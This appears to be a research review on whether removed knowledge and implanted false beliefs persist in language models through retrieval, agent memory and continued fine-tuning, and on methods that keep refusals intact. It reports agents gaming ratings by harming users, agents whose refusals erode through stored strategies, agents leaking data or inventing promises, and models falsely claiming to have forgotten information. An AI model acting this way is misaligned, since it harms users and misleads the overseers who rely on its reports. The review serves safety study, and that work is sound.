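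Saka also found a kind of update that did not reduce the model's mathematical ability. The model sorted examples with a rule in its prompt, then trained a small set of extra weights to sort them the same way without the prompt. It scored 0.83 without the prompt and 0.84 with the rule in the prompt, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the rule concerned sets of three whole numbers, which is much less to learn than a scientific subject with thousands of separate facts.

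If someone finds a way to write many facts into a working model without harming it, the only protections for a subject filtered from the training data will be its rarity in the data the model keeps learning from and any screening the developer applies. For now, Saka recommends that systems store facts externally and look them up.

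## Can removed knowledge return through retrieval and stored memory?

Storing facts outside the weights, as Saka recommends, avoids damaging the model, but it also gives removed knowledge another way to return. Suppose a developer filters lock-picking out of the training data for a home-repair assistant. A user asks why a key sticks. The assistant reads a manufacturer's manual, works out how the pins in the lock move, and saves a note. A week later, someone asks about a jammed lock. The assistant builds on its note, using a forum post to work out how to move the pins without a key, and saves that too. After enough such tasks, the notes amount to a guide to lock-picking, even though the weights haven't changed since the developer tested them.

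### Deleting a concept but not its parts

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that deleting knowledge from the weights cannot by itself prevent this. They use "ununlearning" for the return of removed knowledge through text that a model reads. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the removed knowledge, then

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, in other words, the unlearned model behaves much like the original.

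Their example builds concepts out of simpler ones. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer deletes "tiger" perfectly, a user can still describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete "big" or "striped", and the model would then lose zebras. Similarly, a model that can help with school chemistry keeps much of the knowledge relevant to explosives.

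The argument applies equally to data filtering. No deletion method could produce a better result than a model that never saw the word "tiger", and even that model would understand the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also keep filtering what users ask and what the model answers. They expect these filters to have limits too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on context.

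They ran no experiment, and their example makes removed knowledge look easier to restore than it often would be. Two adjectives are enough to restore the concept of a tiger, but a laboratory protocol contains many details that nobody could derive from general chemistry. The user would have to supply those details, and so would need to have the protocol already.

### When supplied text is enough

A document is useful to a model only if the model has the background knowledge needed to understand it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had kept enough general biology to answer questions using an abstract.

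Some unlearning methods damage a model's ability to use removed facts when they are supplied in the prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models with up to 8 billion weights unlearn facts about fictitious authors, then put the relevant fact in the prompt and asked about it. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Models treated with NPO scored 0.81 and 0.84, so they could mostly use the supplied facts. Models treated with RMU scored 0.00 and 0.05, and often produced gibberish even though the prompt contained the answer.

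Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, because customers may want help with their own records after a company has deleted those records from the weights. They added a training term that penalises an unlearned model for answering differently from the original model when the prompt contains the fact. The RMU scores rose to 0.99 and 0.97, while the scores without the fact in the prompt stayed at 0.01. Developers therefore have some choice over whether a model can use a supplied fact, and a developer worried about weapons could leave the extra term out. It is less clear that RMU would stop the attack Shumailov's team describes. In one example, the RMU model also failed when the passage was reworded or required a simple inference, but every version contained the author's name, whereas an attacker would describe the subject without naming it.

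Even if the model can use the text, the user may gain little from its help:

gain = P(success with the document and the model) − P(success with the document alone)

An expert who would succeed 80% of the time with the document alone can gain at most 20 percentage points from a model's help. A novice who would succeed 5% of the time could gain far more, but only if the model supplies the skills needed to use the document. In Peng's test, the passage contained the answer, so anyone who could read it would have done as well alone. A model helps more when the material is scattered over many documents, is in a foreign language, or must be adapted to the user's equipment. It also helps more when it finds the documents itself, because the user then doesn't need to know what to look for.

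Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, gave a memory store and a search tool to models that had unlearned facts about certain authors, but the results are hard to interpret. The team scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. Memory raised scores on the forgotten authors in five of six cases, in one case from 16.8% to 30.1%, though the team notes that neither the memory store nor the search pages contained any record of those authors. Notes about other authors may only have helped the models phrase their answers, since in that same case the score on authors the model was meant to remember rose even more, from 19.1% to 48.8%. Or the notes may have drawn out facts that unlearning had only suppressed, as training on similarly worded questions did in Yoon's experiments. Search lowered scores on both groups of authors, partly because one model often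 returned an empty answer.

### From one document to a growing store

In one-off retrieval, whatever the model works out disappears when the session ends, and the next user has to start again. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that persistent memory removes this limit because an agent can save its conclusions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents (2026)*, a survey, describes how some agents also turn successful attempts into strategies and procedures to reuse later. In the lock example, the assistant could save a tested sequence of steps as well as a fact about pins.

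Accumulation also makes filtering harder. The manual and the forum post may each pass a filter, and only someone who examines the notes together would see what the combination reveals.

There is probably a limit to how much removed knowledge can return this way. Steven Byrnes doubts that text could support the invention of new fields. He argues that language models cope badly with large bodies of interrelated ideas if their training data contained nothing similar. A filtered subject such as virology is much smaller than the centuries of new knowledge he has in mind, and ordinary biology gives the model a foundation for it. His argument therefore suggests that notes could restore particular procedures more easily than an expert's grasp of a whole field. None of the studies below tested whether notes can restore either one.

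### What agents with long memories do

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended or harmful results. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked on a standard set of real software problems over three rounds and distilled its attempts into written strategies. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers then asked the agent to write harmful code, both without the strategies and with them in its prompt. With the strategies, the agent refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

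This experiment measured safe behaviour, not removed knowledge. The model could already write harmful code, and the strategies made it more likely to do so. For filtered knowledge to return, the notes would have to contain the missing facts or a way to work them out.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a memory of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. For example, one medical agent, whose memory showed good ratings for reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the memory, no model made such a choice in any of the 40 cases.

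The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until it collapsed at about round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly, raising the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

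Such effects are difficult to measure in longer use because the tasks change as well as the memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on a mailbox from the American energy company Enron, covering the months before its collapse. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

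They therefore froze copies of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without saving the answers. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. The tests used two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice and one for a university office. The violation rate reached about 30 to 50% for memory designs that search widely through old material, but stayed at around 10 to 20% for a design that favours recent items. The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates do not estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use. Shuffling the interactions changed some of the results but did not remove the upward trend, which suggests that the memory's contents mattered more than the order in which they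 arrived.

In one violation, an agent combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a note about the range for European staff, then promised a third employee £20,000, a figure that appeared in no email. That promise was false, but an agent could also combine harmless documents into a correct and dangerous conclusion, which makes this type of violation especially relevant to removed knowledge.

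### Stored text compared with changed weights

The argument for storing what a system learns as text is that people can inspect and reverse it. The table compares text storage with weight updates.

| Task | Stored text | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| See what the system has learned | Read the notes, if they are in plain language | Infer it from tests and internal activity |
| Block unwanted material | Filter notes when the system saves or retrieves them | Filter the training data before the update |
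| Remove one item | Delete the note and everything derived from it | No reliable method |
| Undo all the learning | Empty the store | Restore an earlier checkpoint |
| Copy what it has learned | Copy some files | Copy the weights, or the part that changed |

Experiments support the fourth row. In *MemEvoBench (2026)*, a benchmark of harmful changes in agents' memories, unsafe answers fell substantially when researchers removed the altered memory. An operator who finds a guide to a filtered subject in a memory store can remove that memory and at least return to the model the developer tested.

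The first row depends on how much text there is. If 1,000 agents share a store and each saves twenty 50-word notes a day, they add a million words a day, which would take one person about 67 hours to read. Automated screening would help. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examined retrieved notes before the agent answered, and it caught 97 to 98% of violations. Judging from its other scores, roughly half its alarms were false. It looked for misplaced information, such as one patient's details in another's reply, whereas a monitor for removed knowledge would have to recognise dangerous conclusions assembled from harmless notes.

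The last row is more worrying when agents share stored notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example in Claude Code, where several agents working on the same task can read one file of notes. Resetting the agent that saved a harmful note does not reset the other agents.

Stored memory may not be readable either. An agent could store internal activity instead of sentences, although the post suggests that such a store might still correspond to identifiable pieces of text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents (2026)* describes how repeated summarising makes notes less accurate, so even plain notes can mislead a reviewer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting (2026)* recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default. By that standard, a small store of plain notes is much safer than changed weights, but a huge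 shared store of summaries may be only slightly safer.

### One note, from creation to deletion

*Forget the Lineage (2026)* follows one piece of information through an agent's memory. A user called Alice mentions her door code, 74200, in a message. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and saves a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200". A week later it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile. The software also indexes the notes for search and makes a nightly backup.

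Alice then asks the agent to forget her message. Deleting the message leaves the code in the fact, the summary and the profile entry, and possibly in the search index, the backup and parts of the database that the software has marked as free but has not yet overwritten. In the paper's experiments, a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into later notes.

A request to forget something may not reach every note. Some systems delete only the notes that a search happens to find, and at least one can overwrite a note but not delete it, according to *Can Agents Forget When Asked? (2026)*. Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that models claimed to have forgotten information they still had. An agent in the middle of a task may also hold copies outside its memory. In *Forgetting Without Restarting (2026)*, deleting the stored record made no difference because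 the item remained in the agent's earlier answer, summary, plan and temporary storage.

Deleting every copy of a fact would still leave clues to it, as in the tiger example. *MemCut (2026)* tested this with 456 invented secrets, each hinted at elsewhere in the conversation. Researchers deleted the message that disclosed the secret and had a language model choose ten more messages to delete. A model could still recover 39 to 76% of the secrets from what remained.

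*Forget the Lineage* proposes encrypting each note with a key computed from the keys of its sources. Destroying the key to Alice's message would make every note derived from it unreadable. But a summary may draw on more than a hundred messages, and deleting any one of them would make the whole summary unreadable. If a user deletes 1% of messages at random, a note with 137 sources has about a 25% chance of surviving (0.99¹³⁷). Similarly, the paper reports that 74.8% of derived notes were lost. Such losses may be acceptable when removing a dangerous subject, but few users would accept them to remove a door code.

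Removed knowledge can also return after every saved note containing it has been deleted. If unlearning only hid a fact, the model may produce it again and save it in a new note, a loop that *Agentic Unlearning (2026)* calls "backflow". If the developer filtered the fact out of the training data, the model cannot produce it from its weights, but the agent can find the same manual and forum post the next time someone asks about a jammed lock.

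## Do implanted beliefs survive later learning?

Later evidence can contradict an implanted belief, unlike the gap in knowledge left by filtering or successful unlearning. Suppose the office assistant with the false launch date expects the launch in March, but it is really in May. Supplier emails and hotel bookings will keep pointing to May, and training the assistant to predict that text pushes it towards the true date.

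A false belief also produces a higher loss than ignorance. An assistant that knew nothing about the launch might give each month a probability of 1/12, so its loss on reading "May" would be −ln(1/12), or about 2.5 nats. If it gave March 99% and May the remaining 1%, its loss would be −ln(0.01), or about 4.6 nats. Correcting the false belief would therefore improve its predictions more than learning the missing month would.

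A false belief can lead a model to expect other things that turn out to be wrong. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model that comes to believe in a newly discovered planet might also expect new editions of astronomy textbooks. An implanted belief can also fade without being contradicted, when later training disturbs the weights that hold it.

### Training on invented documents

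Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, an Anthropic report, described a way to implant a belief by training a model on documents that treat it as true. One proposed use is unlearning, in which plausible falsehoods replace dangerous knowledge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed the method further. One of their false claims is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They implanted such claims in four steps:

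1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including the reasons for it and some of its consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and thought of specific examples. It then wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.
3. The researchers put a short marker at the top of each invented document and left the marker out of the loss. They also added an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model brought up the claim in unrelated conversations.
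4. They fine-tuned a finished chat model on 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 web pages, training it to predict the text as in its original training.

The belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 invented documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as more varied documents when the researchers asked directly about the claim, but much less well when they asked about something that depended on it. The documents also had to agree with one another and state the claim clearly, but making them more realistic helped little.

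### How deeply models believe the claims

Slocum and colleagues measure three aspects of what they call belief depth. The first is whether a model uses the claim when reasoning about distantly related questions. They might ask a model that believes the cake claim to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out, and therefore on how hot they run. The second is whether the belief persists when challenged. The third is whether the model's internal activity represents the claim in the same way as its knowledge of true claims.

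Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the beliefs weakened only slightly when a model was told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. Most also held when a second AI model pointed out contradictions over four turns of conversation. In a smaller test on another model, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the beliefs either, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

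The researchers examined internal activity using probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, trained probes specifically to find the false ones, and tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The table shows how the results depended on the kind of claim.

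| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Found them |
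| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Found them |

The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to a false claim explained close to 60% of the variation in most measures of belief. The stricter probe may detect some quirk of the invented documents, so a finding by it does not prove disbelief.

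These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to implant a plausible falsehood, and the method worked at least as well on larger models. But a challenge in conversation doesn't change the model's weights. A system that keeps learning would also train on the arguments against the belief, so the belief might fade after a month of updates even if it survived four turns of debate.

The newest work looks for a way to implant beliefs without training the model on each new fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model with 8 billion weights on documents about thousands of false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in the prompt. They wanted the model to believe any new fact supplied this way. On simple questions about facts left out of the training, the original model acted on the supplied fact without mentioning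 its source 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and 10,000 facts raised it to 86%.

When a user claimed that authoritative sources disagreed, models trained on documents about a single fact kept asserting that fact more consistently than the new model did. The single-fact models also lost some of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the new model mostly kept it.

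For a system that keeps learning, one advantage of supplying the fact in the prompt is that later training cannot erase the fact, because the operator supplies it again in every session. Sutradhar and Roger did not test this advantage. Later training could still weaken the model's trained habit of believing what is in the prompt.

### Do edited facts survive more training?

More evidence on durability comes from knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited up to 10,000 facts in each of several models, then fine-tuned the models on other material, mainly common-sense questions. They tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training.

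The edits generally decayed. In one case, 25.27% of the edits that had worked stopped working. The table shows some of the success rates for 1,000 edits. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are methods that locate the weights associated with a fact and change them directly.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
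| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

AlphaEdit's edits were usually the more fragile, perhaps because of how it protects other knowledge. It changes the weights only in directions that hardly affect how the model handles existing facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can freely overwrite changes in those directions because doing so does not increase the training loss.

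Some of the lost edits may still be in the weights. When the team fine-tuned only the layers it had not edited, the edited weights stayed the same, yet more edits failed than when it fine-tuned every layer. The failed edits were therefore still stored, but the model could no longer use them. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, and it means that a brief retraining might restore an implanted belief.

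Later training can undo an edit without mentioning the edited fact. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) gives the example of a model edited to say that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. In its experiments, edits could fail even though the later training data excluded every example related to the edited facts. How well the edits lasted depended on the editing method and the later task.

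These results do not directly apply to synthetic document training. Slocum's team also tested AlphaEdit and found that it often implanted one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Training on thousands of varied documents connects a claim to much more of what the model knows, which may help the belief survive later learning. But both methods change a model that has already been trained, and those changes may be as shallow as Deeb and Roger suspect.

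Later training can also displace facts that a model learned in its original training. *Layer of Truth* (2025) mixed false statements into the text used for models' continued training, varying the proportion and the schedule. The models' beliefs flipped after little exposure, even when false statements did not dominate the data. A few repeated true statements could plausibly displace a false belief that a developer added at the end of training in the same way.

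### The false documents in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that false beliefs would make their filtered models even harder to retrain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related biology documents in two ways. The "weak" version changed numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms in ways meant to still look right to a non-expert. In one sample passage, a bacterium grows in square orange colonies. The "strong" version altered the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the data for the final phase of training.

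On multiple-choice questions, the false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material later. On the other tests, the documents were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them. The team found no compelling evidence that filtering plus false documents worked better than filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues did not expect this, since false biology should not teach a model true biology. They suggest that biology-like text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, for instance by recognising plausible-sounding answers. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately did not create coherent false beliefs.

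The second explanation fits Slocum's results well. Slocum's team usually needed thousands of documents that all supported the same false claim. In O'Brien's experiment, one document might change a gene's name one way and the next document might change it another way, so the models had no single falsehood to learn.

A multiple-choice test can also miss a false belief. If the false belief is not among the four options, the model has to choose one of them anyway, and general knowledge of biology may help it choose correctly. A better test would let the model answer freely, then check whether it gives the falsehood the developer implanted.

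The models probably never acquired a well-implanted belief, so the experiment tells us little about how long one would last. It does suggest that implanting false beliefs about a whole field is much harder than implanting false beliefs about cake. A developer would have to invent an internally consistent false version of virology, then write thousands of documents about each important claim.

### How much contrary evidence would it take?

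Suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 99%, which is odds of 99 to 1. If each contrary document is independent of the others and divides the odds by k, then after n documents

odds = 99 / kⁿ

The probability falls below 50% once kⁿ is greater than 99. This takes 7 documents if each one halves the odds (leaving about 44%), and 49 if each one divides the odds by only 1.1 (leaving about 48%).

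How long that takes depends on how often the subject comes up. If a system trained on 100,000 documents a day and one in a million contradicted the claim, its training would include one such document every ten days. Seven documents would take 70 days, and 49 would take well over a year.

An ideal reasoner would count a press release once, however many websites had copied it, but training adjusts a model's weights every time the text appears. Slocum's team found that training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents still implanted the more plausible claims well. In a model that keeps learning, widely copied text might sustain a false belief or remove it, depending on whether the text repeats the error or corrects it.

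The effect of each document on the log-odds also varies, although the calculation above treats it as constant. If a model is choosing between two answers, training on the true one raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The increase is nearly at its maximum when p is 1%, and about half that when p is 50%. A model's confidence in a falsehood may therefore weaken quickly at first and more slowly later.

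A model may also discount a source, learning to predict what its documents say without treating the content as true. This protection seems weak in current models. Slocum's team put a disclaimer at the top of each invented document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The disclaimers weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims. Training on chats in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true did prevent the belief from forming. The same weakness could help a model learn true information, since a model that gives little weight to who wrote a false document may not reject a true one because of its source either.

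Finally, models may give too much weight to the latest evidence. O'Neill's team found that models that lose a fact tend to answer with a newer one, so a single recent correction might change a model's answer while most of the implanted belief remains in its weights.

### A belief that is seldom tested

Some implanted beliefs could plausibly last. The false launch date is easy to correct because the office mentions the real date every day. A false step in a rare laboratory procedure might not come up for years, since most users would have no reason to ask about it and few public documents would describe it correctly. Correcting the error would hardly improve the system's predictions.

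Evidence about related matters might not do much to correct an implanted belief. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that the effect of training a model on political conversations weakened as the questions moved further from the original subject. If corrections behave similarly, a system could learn a lot of ordinary biology without revising one isolated claim.

A model can also use the details of a coherent belief to explain away contrary evidence. Slocum's models defended their claims by citing supporting details from the invented documents, and one of Sutradhar and Roger's models dismissed the true account as outdated. A system that trains on its own conversations might even reinforce a false belief, because answers that repeat the claim become new evidence for it.

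This argument is strongest for the claims that Slocum's probes could not detect, which concern plausible recent events. It is less convincing for dangerous knowledge, where the model may have already learned the truth. When Slocum's team implanted the cake claim in another model, its reasoning still included the fact that baking at 350°F was common advice. The true answer was evidently still available to the model, so later training might only have to strengthen it. If someone tried the false procedure and reported that it had failed, the report would also provide rare contrary evidence that the model had not yet encountered.

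The case also assumes that a belief lasts until something contradicts it, which the editing experiments give reason to doubt. To separate the effect of contradiction from that of further training alone, researchers could implant true and false claims in the same way, matched for their plausibility to the original model. They would then train copies of the model on three streams of text, each for months' worth of updates. One stream would omit the subject of the claims, another would include only indirect evidence, and the third would include direct statements of the truth at a realistic rate, such as one document in a million.

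If the true and false claims faded equally fast in the first stream, the cause would be ordinary forgetting. If the false ones faded faster in the second, the model would be correcting them by inference, and it could lose even a belief that nobody mentioned. If the false claims survived the third, the case for lasting beliefs would be much stronger. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal* (Le-Cascarino) describes a related small experiment that trained a belief into a model and then tried to reverse it, using 34 test questions. A larger version would need to keep testing distant inferences and internal activity as well as direct answers, because a model might start giving the right date while still planning for the wrong one.

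## Can updates be constrained so that removal lasts?

A developer can try to control the updates themselves instead of hoping that a false belief survives or that a removed subject stays rare. Research on catastrophic forgetting suggests four methods: replaying old examples during new training, blocking changes that damage the safeguard, selecting the training data, and proving that a property holds throughout a region of weights. Most of the evidence is about whether models still refuse harmful requests, and only part of it carries over to removed knowledge.

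### How ordinary training weakens refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on a single ordinary task, using only harmless data, and sent it new harmful requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of these requests after training on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 46.4% after training on programming exercises, and 6.2% after training to sort film reviews into positive and negative.

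The damage builds up as a model is fine-tuned on one task after another. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned the chat version of the same model on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages the model's refusal rate, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias. It fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming. The order of the subjects made little difference.

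*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses an explanation from Ji and colleagues. Pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training, so fine-tuning a model tends to move it back towards its pretrained behaviour. If this also applies to knowledge, fine-tuning would tend to undo unlearning and implanted beliefs, because the original knowledge came from pretraining. Removal by data filtering would be more likely to last, because the model would drift back towards a state in which it had never learned the filtered knowledge.

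A perfect refusal score does not show that removed knowledge is still gone, because a model that has the knowledge can still refuse. A model that knows nothing about pathogens may fail the same test by inventing a method instead of refusing.

### Replaying old examples

The best all-round method in Alssum's comparison was dark experience replay (DER). The developer stores some examples from the safety training, together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. During later training, the model sees these examples again and pays a penalty if its scores have changed:

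total loss = loss on the new task + λ · (current scores − stored scores)²

The number λ sets the weight given to the old behaviour. With 250 stored examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, instead of 66.0%. It scored 22.0% in mathematics, compared with 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

DER also kept unsafe answers to 2.3% when a tenth of the new training data was harmful, or to 3.5% when the developer stored only 50 examples. But in that test the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

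A simpler form of replay did much worse over several tasks. When Guo and colleagues mixed 10% safety data into the training for each subject, the safety score still fell to 64.8 after three subjects and 50.9 after five. They did not test DER, so it is unclear how much storing the model's output scores would have helped.

Preserving refusals through replay requires storing a set of harmful requests and polite refusals. Replay is awkward for unlearning because repeating an unlearning procedure usually requires storing the text that the model was meant to forget. A publisher who asked for a novel to be deleted may not accept a permanent copy in the training system, and a store of dangerous protocols would be worth stealing. DER suggests a partial workaround, keeping only questions and the unlearned model's uninformative answers to them. The questions could still reveal something, but much less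 than the protocols.

Even then, 250 examples would probably not be enough. Refusing is a general habit, so practising it on some requests helps a model keep refusing others. Forgetting one fact does not make a model forget related ones, so the developer might need questions about every fact that matters. Replay also trains what a model says, so it could keep an answer suppressed while the knowledge remained in the weights. This matters less for an implanted belief, where the developer mainly wants the model to keep giving the false answer and can freely keep the invented documents.

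### Blocking changes that do damage

Another approach is to protect the weights that the safeguard depends on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving each weight w away from its value in the safe model:

total loss = loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) · F · (w − w_safe)²

Here F, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's safe answers are to that weight. The results are poor. After mathematics training with EWC, Alssum's model still gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests. After programming training, the rate fell from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved also fell from 20.7% to 8.5%.

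The method called learning without forgetting penalises changes in the model's internal activity on the new training data. It requires no stored safety examples, so it would suit a developer who has to destroy the deleted text. With this method, 2.7% of answers were unsafe after the mathematics training, but 55.6% were unsafe when a fifth of the new data was harmful.

Gradient projection changes the direction of each update. Let g be the direction that best teaches the new task, and s the direction that most improves the model's performance on safety examples. The method subtracts the part of g that lies along s:

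g′ = g − [(g · s) / (s · s)] · s

Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (3, −1) and s = (2, 1). Then g · s and s · s are both 5, so g′ = g − s = (1, −2). The overlap g′ · s is zero, so a small step along g′ leaves the safeguard roughly unchanged. But the model learns the new task half as fast, because g · g′ is 5 while g · g is 10.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use projection for the opposite purpose, to protect a model's general abilities during safety training. They point out that it guarantees preserved performance only to first order and only on the examples the developer chose. The protected directions also shift as the model learns, so the developer has to recalculate them.

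Guo's method, SafeAnchor, combines projection with monitoring:

1. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which small weight changes most affect the model's safe answers. On average, about eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect.
2. While the model trains on a new subject, it removes most of each update along those directions. It is strictest in the layers that matter most for safety. A separate penalty discourages changes in the model's answers to the safety examples.
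3. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below its original level, the model trains briefly on safety examples again.
4. It recalculates the protected directions and merges them with the old ones.

After training on medicine, law and programming, the model had a safety score of 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary training. It did almost as well on the new subjects, scoring 61.4 against 62.7 for ordinary training. Projection accounted for most of the safety gain, since the safety score was 82.4 without the penalty and the monitoring. When the protected directions were calculated only once, the full method's safety score fell to 80.1.

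SafeAnchor slows the erosion but does not stop it. After two more subjects, finance and science, the score fell to 81.6, a loss of about two points per subject. One possible reason is that the penalty compares each model with the one just before it, so small changes can add up. The monitor compares each model with the original, but it tests only refusals.

To use this method to keep removed knowledge from returning, the developer would have to block updates that make the removed answers more likely. The gradient-overlap account explains why harmless text can produce such updates. But the developer needs the correct answers to calculate which direction to block, and so again has to keep the deleted material. A subject with thousands of separate facts would also probably involve far more than eight directions per layer, and blocking them all could prevent the model from learning much about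 related subjects.

### Choosing what the model learns from

Bach and colleagues found that training examples with large gradients weakened safety most. The size of an example's gradient shows how strongly it changes the model's weights. When Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, trained on 3,000 large-gradient examples, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. Training on 3,000 examples with mid-sized gradients raised it only to 5.8%.

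Their method therefore works on one batch at a time. It drops examples with an unusually high or low loss, calculates a gradient for each of the rest, and trains only on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested it on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, averaged over the four stages.

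| Model | Ordinary training | Random fifth of the data | EWC | Middling gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 17.4 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 40.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

The random selection matters because training on less data is itself safer, and this accounts for about half of the improvement on Llama 3.1 and about a fifth on Qwen2.5. The method needs no safety examples but takes 51% more computing power. Performance on the new tasks stayed about the same or improved. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

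The filter rejects examples with large gradients, whether or not their subject is dangerous. When Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 examples, those with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. The models had learned to give long answers, so short ones produced large gradients. If text on a subject new to the model also produces large gradients, the filter could accidentally keep out some knowledge that was removed from the original training data, but it would also reject useful new facts.

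A developer could also screen passages by subject, but a filter that judges them one at a time can miss what individually harmless passages reveal together. Stored notes have the same problem, but a reviewer can at least read them, whereas there is no such text to read once training has combined the passages in the weights.

### Certifying a region of weights

The first three approaches reduce damage but don't rule it out. Bach and colleagues describe aligned models as sitting in a "safety basin", where small random changes to the weights do little harm. Safety collapses abruptly at the basin's edge. They estimate the basin's size by moving the weights in 100 random directions, but training doesn't move them at random, so it might cross an edge that the test missed.

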